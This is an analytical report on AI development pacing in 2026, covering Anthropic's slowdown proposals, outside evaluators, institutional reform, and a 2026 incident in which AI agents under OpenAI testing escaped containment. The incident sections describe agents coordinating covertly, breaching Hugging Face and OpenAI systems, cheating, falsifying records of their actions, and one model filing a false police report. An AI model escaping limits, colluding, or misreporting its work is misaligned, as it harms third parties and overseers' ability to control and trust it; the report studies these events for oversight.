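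Amodei did not mean that companies should stop training models. He thought the pause others had proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about misaligned AI. He thinks current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI also wants more time, but because it doubts that anyone can solve alignment soon.

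| Step | Who has to agree | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic alone for its own part | Six evaluators have worked inside Anthropic since October, and OpenAI has made the same pledge |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace | Competitors, and the US government where antitrust law gets in the way | Several rival chief executives support the idea, and Amodei has proposed a law |
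| Democracies and authoritarian states coordinate | Above all the United States and China | The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |

Anthropic took only the first step of Amodei's plan alone. That step lets outsiders check whether a company does what it claims, which any agreement on pace would need, but it doesn't slow development. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that any real slowdown in the plan always depends on others. Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss limits, and compared a possible international speed limit to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles.

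Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within days and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. The Chinese complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants China's cooperation while keeping advanced chips from it.

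### What the evaluators could see and publish

The evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can look at the private material and publish their conclusions. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's earlier concession about the weakness of Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

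The six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove information in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a removal. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

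Amodei compares this arrangement to banking, in which a regulator's examiners may work inside a large bank. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Amodei has asked governments to require every leading company to have such evaluators, which would bring the arrangement closer to the banking model.

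A METR study begun before the September essay showed both the value of outside evaluators and the limits on what they can tell the public. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version of a common index of AI ability and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in computing power, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop the trend.

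METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's own documents had therefore led readers to underestimate the acceleration while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Under the plan, outside teams are meant to catch such discrepancies, as METR did here.

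METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that publishing the causes of the speedup could show competitors how to go faster. This reason is plausible, but the removals also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

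The report bore directly on the scaling policy. In February, Anthropic had set its threshold for AI that automates research at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood. If Cotra is right, the company reached one of its most serious thresholds within nine months of withdrawing its promise to pause alone.

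### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety by law

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development generally. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law.

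Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version immediately, with an exception for safety research. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work fell short.

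Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it thinks everyone should observe, which gives a rough measure of how much caution it will accept alone.

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer pitiful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Under the proposed law, six waits would add 12 to 18 months, about the low end of the extra time Amodei asked for in September. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait. Häggström wants companies to stop entirely, so the longer wait would not satisfy him either.

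### Whether the race is self-made

Critics argue that the belief that others will build it anyway is partly self-fulfilling. If five companies each believe the other four will never stop, all five keep going. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads other companies to pursue it too, and that any good practices they copy don't make up for this because even the best current practices are far from adequate. The history of the field gives the critics some support. Fear that Google would be careless helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and similar worries led people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

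Amodei replies that commercial competition would exist anyway and that the Race to the Top counteracts it. He can point to Google, which released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive had already endorsed the call for pacing, which suggests that a competitor can endorse pacing without slowing down. The releases don't show how Google would respond to a firm offer to slow down together, because Anthropic's delay was unconditional.

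There is some evidence that such an offer could work. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. A mutual, verifiable promise between competitors can solve that kind of problem. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, so a leading company can stop at least briefly without destroying its business. Anthropic's conditional promise in version 3.0 is a start, but it takes effect only if Anthropic is confident that others are already complying.

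### Who gains from doubting regulators

The other charge is that Anthropic's low opinion of regulators suits its financial interests. A company that expects regulators to fail can conclude that it must keep building, which is also what its investors want. Anthropic named weak regulation as a reason for dropping its pause promise. By September, according to Infobae, it was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in a public share offering. This gives outsiders a reason to ask for better evidence than the company's own judgment of regulators, though it doesn't make that judgment wrong.

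Anthropic's best reply is that it has asked for rules that would bind it. Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, and he wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for a regulator that could hold back its products. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he calls the six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. thezvi judges that Anthropic has sometimes made near-term sacrifices and sometimes not.

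Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the restraint to be expensive.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticized Anthropic, arguing that rules for the largest developers let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Anthropic could gain from weak regulators or from regulators it influences, so we can't decide which of its opinions to distrust from its commercial interest alone. Specific provisions are better evidence. For example, Amodei insists on keeping legal liability, which would be an odd choice for a company that wanted the law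 mainly as protection.

He also has reasons for continuing besides distrust of competitors and governments. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he wants the benefits of AI and believes that people can build it safely. thezvi asked him whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his strategy depends on how adequate he thinks governments are, and a working treaty should change it. If he would not, better governments would affect how fast he builds but not whether he builds.

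Amodei added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". That is in some tension with the company's February argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic is sure that its own next model would be disastrous, because building it before a competitor does would then do no good. But Anthropic is more likely to be unsure, and in that case the February argument implies that it should continue.

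## How firms and governments responded to the AI agent breaches of 2026

In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic about civilization if he expected gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on neat charts. Something like that series may have begun in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, broke into the computers of real organizations while the agents' developers were testing them. The damage was limited and the companies admitted the breaches, so they are a more direct test than Covid-19 of how institutions respond to an AI warning shot.

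### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could break into computer systems. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI explained that it ran these tests with some safeguards switched off, to see the models' full ability, and tried to confine the agents to an environment without open internet access. Agents began getting out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them pass the tests. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack.

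Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they could pass only by cheating, and some recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators checked, agents had falsified small parts of their accounts of what they had done.

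IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. So the harm was modest, but it is alarming that hundreds of agents organized the breach without anyone asking them to.

Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic and Meta said that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false report of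 a murder in July.

### What the companies did

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent swapping messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test that later led to the breach, but those on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a service in its research network. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

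OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board at the time, or understand why it mattered. *Inadequate Equilibria* lists the failure of knowledge to reach decision-makers as its second cause of inadequacy. Here that failure occurred within one company, on a subject the company was testing for.

Hugging Face noticed the breach first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach on 20 July, after agents had also attacked its systems. The agents took over some of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and this set off the alert that led investigators to Hugging Face. Without the attack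 on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, told the public on 21 July, and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it said it would slow the development of its models, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The slowdown included a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

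OpenAI also looked for causes in its own training and found that some runs had accidentally rewarded agents for getting around their limits when the proper tools didn't work. It concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That is more worrying than a security failure alone, because better security would not make the agents less willing to try to get around their limits.

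Despite the first round of repairs, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped again on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until staff intervened. Within days OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

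OpenAI gave up a flagship release that month, which was expensive and not required by law. Amodei's argument that companies can't do much alone would not lead one to expect this. But OpenAI decides when it has fixed the problem, and nobody outside can hold it to the pause.

OpenAI's disclosures were more grudging. On 16 September it published a policy for reporting such incidents and promised to put openness first even when unsure how much an incident mattered, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian account of a Reuters report. Two months later it had published 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had told California's investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and a company might reasonably leave out the trivial ones, but outsiders can't check which are trivial when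 they can see only about a third of the cases.

### Employees and outside investigators

More than a thousand employees of AI companies supported the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for a possible slowdown. Such a letter helps with a problem described in *Inadequate Equilibria*, that no one can act alone. An engineer who speaks up individually risks their career, but the risk is much smaller when a thousand others sign too. KPBS reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, which would explain why the number of supporters mattered.

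The employees cannot order a slowdown, but the California Attorney General has used their warnings in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former staff on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A company whose own staff have said this publicly will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen an accident.

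The outside investigators had good access within narrow limits. OpenAI first invited them for two days and later extended this to six. It gave them more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they described these agents as often unreliable.

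OpenAI chose the dates the outside reviewers could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the affair. The reviewers could therefore explain how the agents behaved. The reason OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert matters more for judging institutions, but only OpenAI has explained it.

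The investigators also wrote that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had affected some of their judgments while drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation will have the same concern. In late July METR had urged companies to keep systematic logs of misbehaving agents and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. According to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI announced on 16 November, the same day California sued it, that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release.

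### What governments did

American states acted first. In August a coalition of 15 of them demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. California filed suit on 16 November. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general said she had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over AI agents' apparent entry into banks. She did not name the other companies or the banks.

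The federal government preferred an agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord is one page long. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarizes it, each company promises:

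- controls that track whether its models stay aligned and keep out of systems they shouldn't enter
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix what doesn't
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them

These promises are sensible, and July's events show why each was included. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors and sees a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind, so she would gain from a stricter rule, but she also knows the industry.

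On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Infobae, the task force has told all AI companies to report security incidents immediately, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been late with some earlier reports.

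For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December officials met the companies again and set one, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and will "aim" to have held its board committee's first meeting.

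The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took a harder line. One day after the signing, it confirmed an inquiry into the AI industry, which Axios reported had already been running for weeks. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Reuters called it the first official American law enforcement action over rogue AI agents. By early November the agency had not accused anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry also covers METR, the group that investigated the breach, so outside groups that help a company explain an accident can evidently face legal trouble too.

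Between these events, on 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither country promised to build or test anything differently. Still, the two armies in James Miller's 2013 example were racing partly because each could only guess what the other was doing. A channel for reporting accidents is a first step towards reducing that uncertainty.

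### Noticing, acting and binding

The table gives the main delays. The first four rows concern OpenAI, and the others count from the day when it told the public.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees agents on the internet without permission (about 26 May) | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach (20 July) | about 55 |
| Staff let a test continue after an alert (27 June) | The attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | 14 |
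| The attack begins (11 July) | OpenAI connects its agents with it (20 July) | 9 |
| OpenAI makes the connection (20 July) | It stops all work on the research model (25 July) | 5 |
| Public disclosure (21 July) | Alabama announces a subpoena (24 August) | 34 |
| Public disclosure | The United States announces a dialogue with China (25 September) | 66 |
| Public disclosure | Companies sign the White House accord (29 September) | 70 |
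| Public disclosure | The FTC demands documents (14 October) | 85 |
| Public disclosure | California sues (16 November) | 118 |
| Public disclosure | Companies are due to have hired auditors (31 December) | 163 |

People noticed the breaches late, but by the autumn presidents, prosecutors and chief executives were paying attention, which is much more than Yudkowsky expected in 2013. They saw different dangers, however. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the records showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. California's lawyers dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction fantasy and called the attack an entirely foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI and the outside investigators, by contrast, described agents that pursued a goal nobody had given them.

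If the breaches came from carelessness, companies need better isolation and monitoring. But if agents learn in training to get around their limits, isolation will work only until they are capable enough to defeat it. Treating the breaches as carelessness does have one practical advantage, because courts have long experience with careless companies and none with misaligned AI.

Nearly everyone did something within four months, whereas the American government took about four years after Covid appeared to tighten its reviews of dangerous virus research. But sending a letter, opening an inquiry or filing a lawsuit is much easier than writing new research rules, so the comparison makes the response to AI look somewhat better than it was. The company that caused the accident took the most costly step, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

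The responses do little to bind companies, and none prevents a company from running the same test again. OpenAI can end its pauses whenever it chooses, and Trump's phrase describes the accord accurately. The state and European laws already in force mostly require disclosure. Prosecutors and the FTC can legally compel companies to hand over documents, which is useful because OpenAI allegedly gave California little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages that described some of the incidents in general terms.

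In its lawsuit, California has asked for an order that would make OpenAI stop the practices that the state says endangered the public. The suit is based on general laws about public nuisance and unfair competition, not directly on SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law. California also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI bodies it is suing. The order matters more than the penalties. If a court counted 80 violations, they would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count many more. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. That may be true, but it is also an argument for a rule that covers them all. The court hasn't yet ruled on any of the allegations.

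The prospect of lawsuits may already influence companies. OpenAI was preparing to go public when it began its pauses. Anthropic warned investors in its own filing that the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It is hard to tell how much of the companies' caution came from concern for safety and how much from fear of liability, but fear of liability would give them a reason to stay cautious after public attention fades.

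### How a pessimist and an optimist read the record

Someone who shares Soares's view of warning shots would start with the 55 days. OpenAI had money, experts and a direct interest in catching its own agents, yet the agents were back on the internet two days after it finished its repairs. OpenAI published what had happened, so governments learned about it in unusual detail. The national government with the most power over these companies responded with a one-page promise and a new word for AI. On this reading, the breaches were about as clear a warning as anyone could hope for, yet four months later companies could still legally do everything they had done in July.

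The pessimist can also doubt that there will be many more chances. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". These agents falsified records clumsily and on a small scale, leaving enough evidence for a long investigation, but a more capable group might leave less.

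An optimist would say the response exceeded the doubters' predictions. Soares expected governments to achieve nothing, or almost nothing, after a warning shot. Within 118 days, the breaches led to subpoenas, a lawsuit, a federal inquiry and talks between the two main rivals, although no one had died. A leading company halted its own training twice and gave up a product. Shah's modest forecast of "some coordination to not do the most risky things" fits this response fairly well. An accord that was vague in September had deadlines by December, and the ozone treaty also began with terms too weak to work.

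The two agree on almost all the facts. They disagree about whether binding rules will follow, and whether they will come before an irreparable accident. Since AI was already speeding up its own development that autumn, an optimist has to expect governments to move faster than they did on seat belts or smoking. Four months is too short a period to tell whether they will.

The pessimistic reading would look much weaker if, before any worse accident, the United States passed a law that let an official stop a training run or a test. A court order that stopped OpenAI's most dangerous tests would matter less because it would bind only one company, but it would still count against Soares's argument.

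The optimistic reading depends heavily on OpenAI's restraint, so the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, or a stronger model, will test it. The reading holds up if outside evaluators first confirm that the model stays within its limits and publish their reasons. If OpenAI instead releases the model on its own assurance while the accord's deadlines slip, then the warning shot led only to pauses that delayed the schedule by a few months.

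## Improving institutions in general as a way to reduce AI risk

Most people in this dispute take the competence of governments and companies as given. A smaller group has tried to improve it by working on institutional decision-making, which means how governments and other large organizations gather evidence, forecast and choose. They hope that institutions that make better decisions in general will also make better decisions about AI.

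The breaches of 2026 make it look reasonable to hope that improving institutions in general would reduce AI risk. OpenAI's staff let a dangerous test continue after an alert, and the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know that the agents had a message board. Avoiding those mistakes didn't require an understanding of alignment, and a better way of passing bad news upwards might have been enough.

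### What the advocates propose

In 2017, 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, began recommending work on improving institutions. Its *New problem profile* introduced the work with the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which cost trillions of dollars and killed thousands of people. American intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, and readers had to guess what probability they meant.

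The charity 80,000 Hours is now fairly cautious about work to improve institutions. Its *Improving decision making in key institutions* covers forecasting, prediction markets (where people bet on future events), methods for combining experts' judgments, company governance, voting reform, and ways of making governments consider future generations. The charity calls progress "moderately tractable" and guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of reform it finds most exciting. It also says that the people it consulted disagree a lot about where to focus.

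Moss, Clayton and Green, who set up the group that became the Effective Institutions Project, defined the aim as improving the technical quality of the most important decisions and bringing them closer to the values of effective altruism. They left open whether any intervention could reliably make a difference at scale, and planned to review the evidence.

The Project later tried to estimate what such work could achieve, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example. It assumed that the FDA influences between 0.1 and 5 percent of the existential risk from pandemics. It guessed that deliberate reform could remove 60 percent of the agency's contribution to existential risk, and that other reformers would achieve half of that reduction anyway. On these assumptions, reforming the FDA would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe this century by at most 0.05 percentage points,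 and more probably by 0.0001 to 0.001. The Project stressed that these numbers were rough.

A reduction of 0.001 percentage points is one chance in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save about 80,000 lives on average, so a cheap reform could easily be worth doing. But most of the estimated benefit comes from reducing pandemic risk. The Project thought the FDA influenced no more than a thousandth of the risk in the category that includes AI.

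For a general reform to reduce AI risk much, it has to pass four tests:

- Does it actually make the institution more competent?
- Does it reach the bodies that decide about AI?
- Does it take effect in time?
- Does it help safety more than it speeds up AI?

### The forecasting tournaments

The best evidence on competence comes from studies of forecasting. Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to estimate the probabilities of events up to five years away, such as a peaceful end to apartheid. Their forecasts were often little better than simple statistical rules, or even chance.

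In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament to see whether anyone could improve on this. Five research teams answered the same questions about world affairs, about 500 in all, most of which were settled within a year. IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, the score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 70 percent before an event that happens scores 0.09, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

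IARPA wanted the teams to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the fourth. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, reported beating it by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. If the control group scored 0.20, a 60 percent improvement would be like a well-calibrated forecaster who is equally sure of every answer going from being right about 72 times in 100 to about 91.

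Teaching people to forecast produced only a small part of this gain. A training course of less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11 percent. Working in teams helped too. Each year the project also grouped together the top 2 percent of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters. It then combined everyone's forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and moved the average away from 50 percent. This adjustment makes sense because each person has only some of the evidence. If ten people with different clues each say 70 percent, their combined evidence probably supports a forecast above 70 percent.

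So a ministry that sends its staff on a course can expect to improve by perhaps a tenth. To get the rest of the improvement, it would have to score its officials, listen most to those who score well, whatever their rank, and use a formula to settle their disagreements, which few ministers or senior analysts would like.

Newspapers also reported that superforecasters were about 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified material. That claim is weaker, because the comparison was with a prediction market for intelligence staff, and much of the gap may come from a better formula for combining forecasts rather than from better forecasters.

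The tournament also tested only one kind of question. 80,000 Hours points out that nobody has shown that people can reliably forecast vaguer matters, or events more than a few years away. Many of the important questions about AI fall into one of these groups.

### What governments did with the forecasts

American intelligence agencies fixed the fault in the Iraq judgment in 2015, twelve years after the invasion. A directive that year tied analysts' phrases to ranges of probability, so "highly probable" now means 80 to 95 percent.

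The agencies did less with the forecasts themselves. They had opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010, and one comparison found it more accurate than analysts' written reports on the same questions. The market closed in 2020. Britain started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site for officials, the same year. Within twelve months, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Public accounts give participation figures but little evidence of whether the forecasts changed any minister's decisions.

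Forecasts turned out to be cheap to supply, so the main obstacle seems to be that few decision-makers want them. An analyst who writes "70 percent" builds up a record that can embarrass them, and can avoid this by writing "a serious possibility", which can't be proved wrong. *Inadequate Equilibria* describes this kind of failure, in which the people who would have to change don't benefit from changing. 80,000 Hours suspects that getting past bureaucratic barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques.

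### A reform that built state capacity

Forecasting concerns judgment, but governments also need the capacity to carry out their decisions. One of the largest experiments on this took place in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which wanted to pay pensions and wages for public work using cards with fingerprint checks. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar got the government to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, so they could compare places that had the cards with places still waiting.

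Two years later, only about half of the payments in the first group of subdistricts used the new system. Even so, workers got their money faster and more predictably, and the share of wages lost before reaching them fell by about 40 percent. The time workers saved was worth as much as the system cost. By the standards of institutional reform, the government had quickly become better at the difficult task of paying workers.

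SDG Action's *Building effective institutions* cites an analysis by Matt Andrews, who studies institutional reform, that gives reform projects about a 50-50 chance of producing better institutions. Andrews finds that many countries adopt donor-sponsored reforms, but that these regularly fail.

The Indian reform had advantages that AI policy mostly lacks. Officials could define success exactly and count the missing rupees, and the people they served noticed the difference at once. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release has none of these advantages. The nearest equivalent in AI policy is probably chip inspection, which is also mostly counting.

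### Reaching decisions about AI, and in time

Most reforms that make a state more competent have no direct effect on AI. The bodies that matter for AI risk are a small number of companies, the White House, the Chinese leadership, the European Commission, and a few legislatures and courts. Improvements at a pensions ministry might eventually spread to these bodies, but nobody has shown that this happens.

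Reforms to a body that does make decisions about AI can still fail. 80,000 Hours gives OpenAI as an example of better company governance, because a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity controlled the business. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. People still dispute whether the board was right, but its formal control gave it little power once employees and investors opposed its decision.

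The methods also have to work on questions about AI, and the best general forecasters have done badly on those. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked superforecasters and specialists about the future of AI and other dangers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the specialists.

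Four benchmarks that tend to rise together are a small sample, and both superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress on them. Still, AI is the subject for which advocates of improving institutions most need the forecasting method to work. Superforecasters do well partly because they start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for elections and wars but poorly for a technology that has broken its own trends. A government that had fully adopted the method that won in 2011 might have been less worried about AI than one that asked the specialists.

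Timing is probably the biggest obstacle to general reform. The Iraq lesson took twelve years to become a rule. The tournament ended in 2015, and government still makes little use of its methods. If AGI arrives around 2032, the median forecast of MIRI's researchers in 2023, a ten-year civil service reform that begins now would finish too late.

Advocates can rightly answer that this applies only to slow reforms, and that some useful habits are quick to introduce, such as asking for a probability, naming one official who can stop a test, or rehearsing an emergency. But the quick reforms are also small, like the one-hour course.

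### Whether competence speeds AI more than safety

A reform could pass the first three tests and still do harm. In the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, Amodei said he, Steinhardt and others were trying to improve honesty in science. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that this might be bad, because better science would speed up AI development more than safety work. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky concedes that this argument is harder to make about scientific debate in particular, but says he had lately felt "ambiguous" about whether news of academic growth was good or bad.

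Karnofsky replied that the system needed little fixing. He was mostly discussing transparency in AI, but his reply also bears on Amodei's question. Reform won't speed up AI much if a small change is enough to make researchers careful, but if making them careful requires rebuilding all of science, AI development will get most of the benefits of better science long before researchers become careful.

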